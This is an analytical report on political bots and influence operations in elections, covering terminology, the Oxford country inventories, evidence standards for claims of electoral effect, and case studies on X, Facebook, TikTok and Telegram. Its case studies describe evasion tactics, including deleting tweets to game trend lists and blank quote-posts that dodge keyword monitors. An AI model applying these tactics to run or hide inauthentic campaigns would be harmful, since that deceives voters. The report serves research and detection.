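# Political bots in elections and referendums: their forms, their disguises and the evidence on their reach

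## What political bots are, and what a claim about them must show

Political bots are social media accounts, run wholly or partly by software, that join public debate about elections, referendums or policy, usually while posing as ordinary people. Their operators use them to make a candidate look popular, push a message up a platform's rankings, harass opponents, or flood a conversation with irrelevant posts. Governments, parties, hired firms and private enthusiasts have all run them. Researchers began documenting them around 2010, and since the Brexit referendum and the US presidential election of 2016, people have often suspected them of interfering in close votes. These suspicions are hard to judge because people use the word "bot" for several different things and often treat proof that bots took part in a debate as proof that they changed its outcome.

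### The terms

In this report, a bot is an account whose posts or reactions come from software. A bot need not be political or dishonest. Woolley's *Bots and Computational Propaganda* cites the *Los Angeles Times*' Quake Bot, which writes and posts stories automatically. A political bot takes part in political debate. *An Uncertain Future for the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson and Baker, 2025) reports that a network of automated accounts promoted Ghana's governing New Patriotic Party on several platforms ahead of the December 2024 presidential election, using messages written by ChatGPT.

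A sockpuppet is a fake persona that a person runs. Bradshaw and Howard (2017) report in *Troops, Trolls and Troublemakers* that a handful of dedicated employees in Serbia ran fake accounts to draw attention to the government's agenda. A cyborg account, which a person and a program run together, falls between a bot and a sockpuppet. In *Unpacking the Social Media Bot*, Gorwa and Guilbeault (2018) discuss a case from the 2017 British general election in which some users volunteered their own real profiles for political automation.

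Other terms describe how the accounts are organised. A botnet is a set of automated accounts under common control. *Industrialized Disinformation* (Bradshaw, Bailey and Howard, 2021) uses Honduras as its example of a highly automated campaign. Public institutions there, including the national television station, set up bots that investigators traced to a single range of IP addresses (the numbers that identify connections to the internet). A troll farm pays people to run fake personas. The best known is Russia's Internet Research Agency, which reportedly employed hundreds of bloggers who wrote under invented identities. Whether it changed any American votes in 2016 is a separate question.

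Astroturfing means making an organised campaign look like spontaneous public support, whether or not it uses any of these accounts. Brazilian researchers uncovered a network that passed claims from former president Jair Bolsonaro and his allies through influencers and media outlets until, according to Vesteinsson and Baker, the claims looked like authentic expressions of support.

### Why researchers disagree about what a bot is

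Researchers use these terms less consistently than they are defined here. Gorwa and Guilbeault sort what people have called bots into six groups. Crawlers and scrapers index the web for search engines and don't interact with people. Chatbots converse through a text or voice interface. Spambots, in the older usage of computer security, are computers that malware has hijacked, and a "botnet" is a network of them. Social bots produce content and interact with people on social media, and political bots are a subtype of these. The fifth group is sockpuppets and the related "trolls", and the sixth is cyborgs.

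Each group has its own research community, but the communities use the same words. Security researchers used "socialbot", one word, for an adversary with a fabricated identity who infiltrates a network of users, while social scientists used "social bot", two words, for almost any automation that interacts with people. In Polish public debate, "troll" and "bot" are nearly interchangeable. Some researchers have published experiments with "bots" that they operated by hand.

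The confusion affects how people read bot statistics. Woolley and Howard (2016), in *Political Communication, Computational Propaganda, and Autonomous Agents*, introduced political bots by remarking that bots make up nearly half of all online traffic. Gorwa and Guilbeault found that the traffic in such figures comes mostly from crawlers and similar programs used by search engines. Half of web traffic may well be automated, but that is little evidence about political debate.

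Cyborgs are harder to classify because there is no agreed threshold for how much automation makes a person one. Someone who schedules a week of posts with TweetDeck is using software to post, and so is the BBC when its accounts publish headlines automatically and an editor occasionally steps in. Two careful researchers can disagree about the same account because they set the threshold differently, and more data won't resolve that disagreement.

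Gorwa and Guilbeault propose three questions to ask of any account, rather than a single definition. How does it work (structure)? What does it do, and does it present itself as a machine or impersonate a person (function)? What does someone use it for, and with what social effect (use)? Automation falls under the first question and deception under the second, and neither implies the other. The Quake Bot is automated and open about it. The Honduran accounts were automated and deceptive, while the Serbian ones were deceptive but run by people. Israel's government, which had more than 350 official accounts at the time of the 2017 Oxford study, communicated about politics on a large scale under its own name.

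A program that detects automation would therefore flag the Quake Bot and miss the Serbian office. Operators also switch between automation and human control. Bradshaw and Howard report that when platforms blocked many of the government-sponsored spam bots harassing journalists in Mexico, human agents went back to running the accounts themselves. The campaign was as deceptive as before, but anyone judging it by the number of bots would have concluded that the problem had shrunk.

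Other typologies classify bots by purpose. Dubois and McKelvey (2018), in *Canada*, distinguish amplifiers, which game digital systems to promote a message, and dampeners, which suppress one, from two benign kinds: transparency bots, which disclose information, and servant bots, which maintain services. That scheme suits a study of harms, but the distinction between automation and deception is more useful for judging a claim about a particular vote.

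### The first cases

Political bots appeared early on Twitter, which was founded in 2006, let outside programs post through its interface and encouraged developers to experiment. The computer scientists Panagiotis Metaxas and Eni Mustafaraj documented a small network of automated accounts that ran a smear campaign there against a candidate in the January 2010 special election for a US Senate seat in Massachusetts. Around the midterm elections that November, Jacob Ratkiewicz and colleagues at Indiana University searched Twitter for astroturf. Woolley counts both teams' work among the foundations of the field.

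The Russian bot campaign of December 2011 had a different purpose, which was to drown out discussion. After a disputed parliamentary election, activists used Twitter to discuss the vote and mobilise, and the bots clogged their hashtags. (Gorwa and Guilbeault, who consider this campaign more sophisticated than the Massachusetts effort, link it to the presidential election, but that followed in March 2012.) Such a campaign can succeed without persuading anyone if it makes a hashtag useless to the people organising with it, so a study that looked for changed opinions could miss its effect.

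### Computational propaganda and the Oxford inventories

By 2016 there were enough such cases to warrant a general name. Woolley and Howard, in their introduction to a set of workshop papers, defined computational propaganda as the combined use of social media platforms, autonomous software agents and big data to manipulate public opinion. The term now usually also covers the people who direct the software and write much of the material.

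The Oxford project then began to list the countries that had what it called cyber troops, government or party teams whose task is to manipulate opinion online. Its researchers searched news reports by keyword, discarded the unreliable ones, read the secondary literature and consulted country experts. The first list came out in 2017, followed by *Challenging Truth and Trust* (Bradshaw and Howard, 2018), *The Global Disinformation Order* (Bradshaw and Howard, 2019) and the 2020 edition (Bradshaw, Bailey and Howard).

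| Edition | Countries with organised manipulation | Of these, countries where parties or politicians took part | Languages of the news the team searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 28 | no total given | English only |
| 2018 | 48 | 30 | 8, plus BBC Monitoring |
| 2019 | 70 | 45 | 12, plus BBC Monitoring |
| 2020 | 81 | 61 | 8, plus BBC Monitoring |

The rise from 28 to 81 countries on these lists does not measure the spread of bots around the world, though journalists often quote it that way. Many of the entries have little to do with bots. In the 2020 edition, Bradshaw and colleagues found automated accounts in 57 of the 81 countries and human-run accounts in 79. The human-run group includes real people posting as themselves, such as the teenagers whom a pro-Trump youth group enlisted that year. Bradshaw and Howard also counted micro-targeted advertising in 2019. In 2017 they had included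 the Czech Republic for an office of about twenty people who posted fact-checks, with no fake accounts on record. Each country also counts once, whatever the size of its operation, so the 2017 list gives that office the same weight as China's estimated two million people promoting the party line.

The rise in the number of listed countries does not measure growth in activity either. Bradshaw and Howard said in 2019 that part of it came from better search terms and from journalists who had learned what to look for. Their own dates suggest that this part was large, because most of the countries added in 2018 were late discoveries. For thirteen of the twenty, the table gives a first report from 2016 or earlier, before the 2017 edition appeared, including Austria (2005), Nigeria (2007) and Malaysia (2008).

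The University of Oxford's *Social media manipulation by political actors an industrial scale problem* (2021), a press release for the 2020 edition, reports campaigns in each of the 81 "surveyed" countries. Those 81 are the countries where the team found evidence of campaigns, so the rate was bound to be 100 per cent. The team warns that some operations have not been reported, and it leaves out lone operators and groups with no formal tie to a government or party. A country's presence on the list also does not show how many voters saw the material or how it affected them.

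Newer evidence of this kind comes mainly from Freedom House, an American organisation that scores countries on internet freedom. Vesteinsson and Baker report that, of the 21 indicators it tracks, the one for manipulation of online information has declined the most over fifteen years. This indicator also covers government pressure on news outlets to follow its line, so it too is broader than bots. The 2025 edition assessed 72 countries. Freedom House paused coverage of 34 of them for 2026 (Vesteinsson, 2026, *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet*), so a count from the remaining 38 would not be comparable with earlier ones.

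### Five links between a bot and a result

The claim that bots swung a vote is really five claims, each of which depends on the ones before it:

1. The accounts were fake or automated.
2. They belonged to one operation.
3. Real voters saw their posts.
4. Seeing the posts changed what those voters thought or did.
5. The change was larger than the margin of the result.

Most published research on political bots concerns the top of this list. The well-known bot counts for the Brexit referendum and the 2016 US election are evidence about the first item. Dubois and McKelvey answer "Yes" to whether bots are active in Canada and "Maybe" to whether they are influential. Woolley's review of work up to 2019 found that research showing large offline effects "remains slim" and that few researchers had connected bots to electoral outcomes.

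A claim about bots can become stronger as people repeat it, as in this invented example. Researchers collected posts from 300,000 accounts that had used the hashtags of a harbour referendum and ran a detection program over them. The program labelled 9,000 accounts, or 3 per cent, as probably automated, and these had written a fifth of the posts. Yes won by 51 per cent to 49 on two million votes. The researchers wrote that 9,000 accounts showed signs of automation. Without collecting any new evidence, the university's press office then wrote that bots had flooded the referendum debate, and a newspaper ran the headline "Bot army swung harbour referendum, study finds".

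The team's evidence supports the first link, though the program may have mislabelled some very active human users. The 9,000 accounts could have a dozen owners, such as a Yes campaign, a No campaign, the local paper's news feed and a sunglasses seller who adds popular hashtags to every post. Without evidence for the second link, the accounts can't be called an "army", and those on opposite sides may partly cancel out. The one-fifth figure measures how much the accounts posted, and even an account with no followers can post a lot. The study has no data on who read the posts, or on whether those readers lived in the area and could vote. If most of them already agreed with the posts, the posts may have had no effect.

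Yes led by 40,000 votes. Each voter whom the bots moved from No to Yes widened the gap by two, so to change the result they would have had to convert more than 20,000 people, after subtracting anyone they drove the other way. If they only brought out extra Yes voters or kept No voters at home, they would have had to affect more than 40,000 people. Researchers cannot tell from a count of accounts whether the real number was 30,000 or zero.

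Even on generous assumptions, the doubts compound quickly. If each of the five links has an 80 per cent chance of holding, provided the earlier ones hold, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent.

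## Recognising the forms: automated networks on Twitter and X

People usually begin to suspect a bot network when they notice strange behaviour in a public feed, such as a hashtag that suddenly spreads or a hundred seemingly unconnected accounts posting the same sentence. Most published examples come from Twitter, which became X in July 2023. Researchers know more about networks there than on other platforms because its posts are public and, until 2023, outsiders could collect many of them for free.

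Each tactic exploits a particular feature of the site, such as a counter, a ranking, a search box or a reply thread, and leaves its own trace. The trace rarely reveals the motive, because people selling sports bets use most of the same tactics as people trying to influence an election, and sometimes seem to buy accounts from the same shops.

### Mass reposting

A repost puts someone else's post in front of the reposter's own followers and adds to a public count. A network that reposts one message hundreds of times can make it look popular to readers and rank higher in their feeds. Such a network usually shows up as a group of accounts that do little except repost, and do so at the same times.

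*Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (Pote, Flammini and Menczer, 2026) describes an automated network found in the records of 43 influence operations that Twitter shut down between 2018 and 2021. Twelve accounts linked to the Internet Research Agency shared a set of five posting programs and used them only for reposts. The reposts promoted both real outlets, such as *The Guardian* and *Time*, and fake local newspapers with names like "TodayPittsburgh". Activity in four of the five programs rose and fell in the same hours, which suggests a single operator.

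X also lets users undo a repost and make it again, which returns the post to their followers' timelines. Toya, Sugano and colleagues (2026), in *Attentional DoS*, looked for this trick in 4.43 billion reposts from April 2025 to March 2026, all in widely shared threads that X had classified as Japanese. It was rare, but about 895,000 posts were reposted three or more times by the same account, and one account repeated the same repost more than 4,400 times. The later growth in a post's audience was more closely related to the reach of the accounts repeating it than to the number of repeats. The study is exploratory and can't establish cause, but the pattern makes sense, since showing a post to the same few followers again doesn't add any followers. The posts on which several habitual repeaters converged were mostly commercial spam in Chinese.

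### Padding follower counts

A high follower count makes an account look important, and if the followers are real it also provides an audience. Some operators raise the count by using hashtags such as #followfriday, whose users agree to follow one another. Pote and colleagues found such hashtags in operations from several countries, often in accounts that used the same apps as other accounts promoting domestic politics.

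Other operators make people's accounts follow others without the owners' consent. Pote and colleagues investigated a family of online games, RoundYearFun, after players complained that the games were posting and following accounts on their behalf. They connected a nearly empty test account to one game, and the account promptly followed three cryptocurrency accounts and liked four cryptocurrency posts. The owner was not notified. These games promoted cryptocurrency, but the same method would work for a candidate, so an account counted as a fake follower can belong to a real person who has connected it to such an app.

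Buying a network of automated accounts is simpler than building one. *Spambots continue to suppress speech and enable harassment of the Chinese community* (Digital Forensic Research Lab, 2024) describes Chinese-language sellers on Telegram who offer followers, likes, reposts and ready-made accounts. One seller's stock of Twitter and X accounts grew from about 1,400 to 44,000 between February 2023 and May 2024, according to its own balance sheets. Operators can also inflate view counts, which makes it harder to estimate how many real people saw a post.

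### Manufacturing trends

Twitter's trends list showed users words and hashtags that had suddenly become popular. A slogan on the list could reach people who followed none of the accounts promoting it. In *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (2019), Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues worked out how operators in Turkey got slogans onto the list.

The operator chose a keyword and had each account in a network post it once, all within a few minutes. The rest of each tweet was random Turkish words, such as "to organize milk frost deposit panel". The accounts then deleted the tweets, usually within ten minutes. Twitter recalculated its list of trends every five minutes but didn't check whether the tweets containing a keyword still existed, so the keyword trended even though people who clicked on it couldn't see the deleted tweets.

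Deletion also hid the tweets from the owners of hijacked accounts. Many of the accounts belonged to real people who carried on using Twitter normally after signing up for a free-follower scheme that stole their passwords. The researchers confirmed this by enrolling a test account in the scheme. Over six months, the account sent and quickly deleted 563 tweets without their involvement. The tweets contained keywords that were about to trend.

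To measure the scale, Elmas and colleagues combined a list of every Turkish trend since July 2013 with an archive of 1 per cent of all tweets, which included notices of deletions. After labelling several thousand trends by hand, they decided to count a trend as attacked if the archive contained at least four deleted random-word tweets for it, and if these made up more than 45 per cent of all its random-word tweets. In testing, this rule produced no false positives and missed about 1 per cent of attacks. Using it on data from June 2015 to September 2019, they found 19,485 different attacked keywords and 108,682 participating accounts.

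The researchers also recorded the trends lists every five minutes from 18 June to 1 September 2019, to see how much of the visible part of each list was fake:

| Trends list | Average daily share of the top five that operators had attacked | Average daily share of the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 47.5% | 26.7% |
| World | 13.7% | 19.7% |

Attacked keywords' share of Turkey's top five trends peaked at 68.4 per cent, four days before Istanbul's mayoral election was rerun on 23 June 2019. The eleven weeks measured may not be typical. Over all four years, attacked keywords made up 6.6 per cent of the top 50 trends, though this is probably too low, because a 1 per cent sample misses many attacks and the operators aimed for the top of the list.

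The table measures places on a list rather than readers, and many of the keywords weren't political. One of the team's example keywords advertised a café, and only the bots used it. Another was a slogan for Ekrem İmamoğlu, the opposition candidate in Istanbul. It started with an attack and then spread through popular users who got many reposts. By that stage most of the visible activity was genuine, and it is hard to say how much would have happened without the attack.

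The timing of the deletions is the main difficulty for investigators. In 1,166 of 1,650 cases, the operators had deleted every attack tweet before the keyword reached the trends list, so a researcher who began collecting when the hashtag trended would have found only real people. The follow-up study *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends (2023)* reports that operators used the same set of accounts for multiple attacks, so investigators can also look for accounts that recur across attacks. Elmas and colleagues told Twitter about the weakness in July 2019 and again in June 2020, but the attacks were still going on in February 2021. The team looked for the same pattern in other countries and found no reliable case, so the Turkish percentages can't be applied to a vote elsewhere.

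### Flooding a hashtag or a search

A flooding network posts irrelevant material containing the words people are searching for, until the real posts are too far down to find. Russian bots did this to protesters' hashtags in December 2011. Masses of near-identical posts attached to an unrelated keyword are easy to spot, but it is much harder to establish that someone intended to bury the news, as a long argument over Chinese-language spam has shown.

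On 24 November 2022 a fire in an apartment building in Urumqi, in western China, killed ten people, and many blamed the country's strict Covid rules for obstructing the victims' escape. Protests followed in several cities. People who searched Twitter for the Chinese names of those cities found advertisements for escorts and gambling. Michigan Public (2022) reported that some observers accused the Chinese government of trying to drown out the protests.

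In *Content Moderation Survivor Bias*, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory tested this suspicion by running similar searches on different dates. His first search, for 39 city names, began on 29 November and showed spam peaking on the 27th and 28th, at the height of the protests. A longer search showed the spam had been common well before the fire. On 4 December he searched again and found a higher peak in the most recent days, when the protests had largely ended. When he repeated the original search on 8 December, the peak of about 70,000 posts on 28 November had shrunk by almost half.

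Thiel argued that Twitter took several days to remove spam, so the latest few days always looked the worst. Anyone who searches during a crisis will therefore see an apparent surge. He concluded that the spam buried news of the protests, but he found no evidence that anyone had intended this. He added that a government trying to suppress dissent would have flooded the protest hashtags rather than city names. That argument is weaker, because people looking for news of the protests were searching by city.

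DFRLab reached a similar view in 2024, when spam swamped Chinese-language searches for "Australia" on the day a story broke about a Chinese spy there. The links led to working gambling sites. The accounts advertised either betting or sexual services, never both, which suggests several separate businesses and no central operator.

X's management has since taken the opposite position. Domino Theory's *X says China floods site with porn to drown out unrest* quotes the company's head of product, Nikita Bier, who wrote in February 2026 that China floods search results "with porn whenever there is political unrest". He put the pool at 5 to 10 million accounts. Bier may be right, since X can see sign-up and connection records that outsiders can't. But he made the claim in a reply on X, and The Strategist's *Too casually, X tells us how Beijing is spamming Chinese users* criticises the company for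 not releasing data, naming the accounts or explaining how it arrived at the number.

The largest recent measurement is *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected posts that X classified as Japanese between May 2024 and March 2026 and picked out the accounts writing mainly in Chinese. They called a text coordinated if more than three accounts posted it and at least one of them posted it more than three times. An account counted as coordinated if such texts made up at least half its output. They found 734,173 such accounts, with about 495 million posts. The spammers disguised the repetition by varying emoji, links and spacing. One text appeared in 65.6 million posts, but only 2,327 of those matched exactly before the researchers removed these variations.

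The content was overwhelmingly non-political, and in the large threads the team could observe, most reactions came from other coordinated accounts. This supports the commercial explanation, but less strongly than it might seem, because pornography posted to hide a protest would also count as non-political, and the study covers only the Chinese-language accounts that surfaced in X's Japanese stream. A better test would be to count posts as they appear, before X deletes any, and see whether the volume rises with unrest.

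Some campaigns also deliberately mix political messages with spam. Spamouflage, a China-linked campaign, has hidden state messages among spam-like accounts for years. ABC News' *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (2026) reported that it was active again before that November's midterm elections.

### Harassment and intrusion into replies

On X, an account with no followers can reach someone by replying to them or mentioning their name. A harassment network uses this to fill one person's notifications. DFRLab recorded three such campaigns against critics of the Chinese government in the summer of 2024. Bots sent death threats and images of animal abuse to the blogger known as Teacher Li. They sent threats and degrading cartoons to the activist Wang Jingyu and to Vicky Xu, a journalist who had led a report on forced labour in Xinjiang.

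Many of the accounts were less than a month old, and their handles combined an English name with a string of digits, like those of the gambling spambots. Several of the accounts that attacked Xu had posted a link to an account vendor's website, apparently by mistake. DFRLab thinks a state probably backed that campaign and bought its accounts where the spammers did. A thousand such accounts would cost less than $500. None of these cases concerned an election, but a campaign against a candidate or an election official could work in the same way. Its effect wouldn't depend on how many voters saw the messages, because the intended audience would be the person attacked.

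A network can also reach other people's audiences through reply threads. In 2023 Twitter began placing replies from paying subscribers above the rest. Spammers bought subscriptions and left sexual advertisements under popular posts, pushing genuine replies down. Three Chinese-language political bloggers told Voice of America that readers had become less willing to join discussions. The sign of such a network is the same material appearing under many posts on unrelated subjects. The most elaborate recent campaign on X spread its messages this way.

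### The Doppelgänger wave of October 2026

Doppelgänger is a Russian operation best known for imitating the websites of real newspapers. The US Department of Justice has attributed it to two Russian companies, the Social Design Agency and Structura, acting at the direction of Russia's presidential administration. Alethea's *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026) describes a new wave between 7 and 9 October 2026. It targeted the US midterms on 3 November, Israel's election on 27 October and France's presidential election in 2027.

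The wave had three layers. The first was more than 50 invented people, or seed personas, whose accounts were created on 6 and 7 September. Most had Western women's names. Each posted once, in bursts that Alethea describes as synchronised to the second. Some posed as Israelis and wrote in English that they feared American support for their country was collapsing and Democrats had turned against it. Others posed as French voters and blamed President Macron's spending on defence and on Ukraine for hardship at home.

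The second layer consisted of more than 1,000 amplifier accounts. Every one that Alethea sampled was created within the same eight and a half hours on 5 October, and over 99 per cent had no profile picture. Their handles combined a common first name, an American surname and four random characters. The accounts spread the seed posts by quote-posting them, which embeds a post beneath the user's own comment, but they left the comment blank. They placed these quote-posts in reply threads under politicians, news outlets and sports accounts.

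Leaving a quote-post blank helps it evade the many monitoring tools that search the text of posts for keywords, because it has no text of its own to match. A person scrolling through the replies still sees the embedded message. Alethea, which first documented the technique in 2024, calls it "Invisible Ink".

The third layer was a set of clones of Israel's Walla! News and France's *Le Parisien* and *Le Point*. Links in many seed posts led to these sites through a throwaway address, a cloaking page (which typically hides the destination from moderators) and a redirect server. One fake Walla! article claimed that 19 Democratic senators were proposing sanctions over Israeli settlement construction. The operators had registered all three site names on one day in May 2025, two of them seven seconds apart, and had kept them in reserve for 17 months.

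Automated networks have long divided the work between a small group of accounts that write posts and a large group that amplifies them. In 2020, according to Domino Theory, Twitter disclosed a Chinese state-backed network with 23,750 core accounts and about 150,000 amplifiers. The Doppelgänger wave had about one core account for every 20 amplifiers.

Alethea's main figures are consistent with one another. Each amplifier posted about once every 14 minutes, so 1,000 of them would produce about 71 posts a minute, close to the 80 that the firm reports. Reaching 80 would take 1,120 accounts, which is compatible with Alethea's count of "1,000+". At 80 a minute, the estimated total of 150,000 quote-posts would take about 31 hours, well within three days. Alethea's statement that the network could give a single seed post a new quote-post every five seconds is harder to reconcile with these figures,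 because the 80 a minute were spread over 15 French posts, an average of one every 11 seconds for each. Some posts may have received more than the average.

The posting rate also made the network hard to spot one account at a time, because a keen human user might well post every 14 minutes for an hour or two. That rate is suspicious when 1,000 accounts of the same age post at it together, or when one of them keeps it up overnight.

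X suspended many of the amplifiers, and by 10 October only about 38,000 of the estimated 150,000 quote-posts, roughly a quarter, were still visible beneath the seed posts. Thiel's warning about removed spam applies here too, because the removals make the original estimate difficult for anyone else to check.

Alethea says that the posts drew little engagement from real people and that each reply got minimal views. It sees the danger in the infrastructure, which the operators can reuse, and in the fake articles, which AI chatbots might cite because Google had indexed them. The warning is reasonable, but the firm presents this as a risk, not as something it observed on any scale.

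Alethea, the commercial monitoring company that published *Operation Doppelgänger*, sells software for detecting such threats, and the page announcing the report invites readers to request a briefing on their organisation's "risk posture". Because the company gains if readers are alarmed, its admission of low engagement is more persuasive than its language about the threat. The matching creation times and posting schedules are good evidence that the accounts were fake and belonged to one operation. The attribution to Russia rests on similarities with earlier waves, and Alethea acknowledges that commercial vendors sell some of the same components. The report offers almost no evidence that voters saw the posts.

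Another network discovered that year was also large but had little audience. In August 2026 X announced that it had found a farm of 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, after an investigation that touched on American opposition to data centres. Only 200 of them were posting in ways that could manipulate debate over US policy on AI and energy, according to *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging* (Nitzberg, 2026). A Clemson University researcher then examined the bots that X had blamed and found that most had no engagement, according to *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026).

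### What the software does and what people do

The timing of posts by the Doppelgänger operation's amplifier accounts suggests that a program ran them, but nobody outside the operation has published that program. Pote and colleagues had more direct evidence of such programs in older operations, because Twitter used to label every tweet with the app that sent it.

An application programming interface, or API, lets a program post, follow accounts or collect data without anyone opening the website. On Twitter, a developer registered an app and received digital keys for it, and users could then authorise the app to act for them. Most such apps were harmless. Pote and colleagues counted 3,877 apps in the 43 operations. They excluded the rarely used ones and the very popular ones, including Twitter's own, and studied the remaining 496, which had sent 21 million tweets from 8,597 accounts. Because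 of these exclusions, the study can't be used to work out what share of all the operations' posts people sent by hand.

Operators used software to automate repetitive work. One group of 260 accounts in an Ecuadorian operation posted through a single commercial management tool, and the daily activity of about one in six pairs of accounts rose and fell almost in step. The Internet Research Agency had its own programs, with names such as "masss post4" and "masss post5". Two separate sets of its accounts used different versions of these programs to spread the same invented stories, including one about an explosion at a chemical plant in Louisiana. The agency and an unrelated Venezuelan operation also used the same commercial service, which automatically turns items from a news feed into tweets.

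Some operations may have rented their software. Pote and colleagues found 48 apps named "erased" plus a number in campaigns from 12 countries or regions, and they suggest that these apps belonged to a service for hire. The shared name may be weaker evidence than they suppose, since Twitter could have given that label to deleted apps. But one of the apps, with the same number each time, appears in campaigns from ten countries, which is stronger evidence. Investigators who find the same software in two operations therefore can't assume that the same people ran both. Similarly, a network hired for successive votes can have a different client each time.

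People still had to decide whom to attack, which stories to tell and how to avoid being caught. Some disguised their apps with names that resembled those of real apps. Saudi operators called one "Twitter for I phone 0", which looked at a glance like Twitter's official app. Another operator copied the name of Tweetbot for iOS but replaced the capital O with an identical-looking Greek letter.

The label also recorded only how a tweet was sent, and a person may have written the words. The 48 "erased" apps sent almost entirely original tweets, so either people or a text generator had to supply the material. The app's name alone would not show whether an account was a cyborg or fully automated.

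Even so, Pote and colleagues found that the label helped to separate the accounts in 26 operations from ordinary users who discussed similar subjects. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, five other signals, such as shared links and synchronised posting, gave a median score of 0.56, and adding the label raised it to 0.64. X has since removed the label from the data it supplies and made access to the rest extremely expensive for researchers.

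## Recognising the forms: fake users on other platforms and messaging apps

The tactics described so far depend on features of Twitter and X, such as public reposts, a trends list and reply threads that anyone can join. Other platforms work differently, so operators there use different kinds of fake user, and outsiders often see much less of them. A bulk sender on WhatsApp needs working phone numbers and a list of recipients, but has no reason to post in public.

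| Platform and case | Who can see the activity | What outside researchers can collect | Software or people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook: comments praising the governments of Honduras and Azerbaijan | Anyone who opens the comments, though only Facebook can see who controls each commenter | Public posts and comments, with Facebook's approval | Mostly people |
| TikTok: bought likes and comments | Anyone who opens the video | Public videos, comments and like counts, with TikTok's approval | Either, and the counts look the same |
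| Telegram: comments aimed at occupied Ukraine | Anyone who opens the comments under a public channel's posts | Text, times, view counts and forwards | Software |
| Tinder: campaigning in Britain in 2017 | The two people in each chat | Nothing, unless one of them shares the chat | Software, using volunteers' real profiles |
| WhatsApp: bulk messages in Brazil in 2018 | Recipients and members of the same groups | Messages from groups they join or from people who donate their chats | Reportedly software, followed by forwarding by real people |

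### Facebook: Pages that pose as people

Sophie Zhang, a data scientist at Facebook, uncovered two of the clearest cases in her spare time. Her job was to stop fake likes and similar spam, most of which had nothing to do with politics. *Facebook whistleblower* (Ortutay, 2021) recounts that on her last day in 2020 she posted a 7,800-word memo to her colleagues, with evidence that political leaders were using fake accounts to mislead their own citizens.

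Both operations used Facebook Pages, the public profiles intended for businesses, organisations and celebrities, to get around Facebook's limit of one account per person. A single account can create many Pages, and each Page can comment on other people's posts under its own name. If the operator gives a Page a human name and a stock photograph, it looks like another user in the thread.

In Honduras, Facebook removed 181 accounts and 1,488 Pages that had been praising the president, Juan Orlando Hernández. Gleicher (2019), in *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior in Thailand, Russia, Ukraine and Honduras*, linked some of the activity to people who managed social media for the government. Zhang told a British parliamentary committee that Facebook took nine months to open an investigation and eleven and a half to remove the network, and that the network came straight back (Joint Committee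 on the Draft Online Safety Bill, *Consideration of governments draft Online Safety Bill*, 2021).

The Azerbaijani operation was larger. Gleicher (2020), in *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior*, reported the removal of 589 Facebook accounts and 7,665 Pages and connected them to the ruling party's youth wing. The Pages commented on posts by news outlets and politicians, including the opposition, to make the government look popular and its critics isolated. Real people ran most of the Pages from their own accounts, commenting on weekdays during Azerbaijani working hours in what looked like regular shifts.

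Posting during working hours is a useful sign of a paid operation, since unpaid enthusiasts would probably post in the evenings and at weekends too. But only Facebook could see that a few hundred accounts controlled thousands of Pages, and outsiders have to trust its claim of a link to the party.

This network's follower count is a poor guide to its reach, because its comments appeared under posts by outlets with their own readers. About 33,000 accounts followed at least one of the 7,665 Pages, or roughly four for each Page. Gleicher also found that most of the reactions to the comments came from other Pages in the network, so the apparent agreement was mostly fake. The reactions do not show how many people read the comments without reacting.

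Global Voices' *How Azerbaijan's government abused Facebook's loopholes* (2021) describes continued use of the Pages loophole in the year after the takedown. Azerbaijan Internet Watch's *inauthentic pages target independent news platform* examined 549 comments under a cartoon about fuel prices that Radio Liberty's Azerbaijani service had posted. All of them came from fake Pages, and they claimed that the economy was doing well or that the station was lying.

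Some fake engagement on Facebook is automated, but often for commercial reasons. Zhang told the Social Science Research Council about "autolikers", programs that offer people free likes in return for access to their accounts, much like the free-follower schemes in Turkey. The operators use those accounts to like and comment on other customers' posts, or sell the engagement in bulk. Zhang saw such accounts "in droves" in Latin America and Asia. Finding these accounts under a politician's post doesn't show who paid for the engagement.

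Zhang also warned the committee against assuming that fake accounts are behind false stories. Before Britain's general election in 2019, many people posted the same message, which cited a "good friend" at a Leeds hospital in support of a false story about a child photographed on its floor. The repeated wording made observers suspect bots. Zhang and her colleagues investigated and found no evidence of fake accounts; people had copied and pasted the text. She acknowledged that this could not rule out a very well-hidden operation. In her experience, though, real people spread most misinformation, and fake accounts mostly posted things that would have been unremarkable if a real person had posted them.

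Both of her main cases were also domestic. Fact-checkers from five countries, interviewed for the Reuters Institute's *What fact-checkers in Central and Eastern Europe learnt* (2026), similarly advised colleagues not to let Russian interference distract them from domestic politicians and activists, who often produce the most viral falsehoods.

### TikTok: engagement as a way into the feed

Most TikTok users watch what the recommendation system picks for them, including videos from people they don't follow. Because the system considers how viewers react, an operator can try to promote somebody else's video by adding likes and comments, without posting any videos. TikTok said it removed networks of fake accounts promoting candidates around Romania's 2024 presidential election.

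On a typical social media post, €10 buys about 90,000 fake views, 10,000 likes or 200 comments, according to figures from NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence reproduced in the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index's *Methodology*. A fake comment therefore costs about 450 times as much as a fake view. This makes an unusually high view count weak evidence of popularity, while hundreds of relevant comments would at least have taken more money or effort to produce.

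TikTok lets approved academics in the United States and Europe collect public videos, comments and counts. They can look for accounts that repeatedly comment together, or for the same text under many videos. They can't see which accounts watched a video, or how far the recommendation system spread it because of bought engagement. They also can't tell whether a like came from a program, a paid worker or a hijacked account.

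### Telegram: automated comments in occupied Ukraine

Telegram combines private messaging with something closer to broadcasting. A group can have up to 200,000 members, any of whom can write in it. A channel can have unlimited subscribers, but only administrators can post (*Uncovering the Dark Side of Telegram*, 2021). Many channels, however, let readers comment under each post, so an operator of fake accounts can reach a channel's audience without attracting subscribers.

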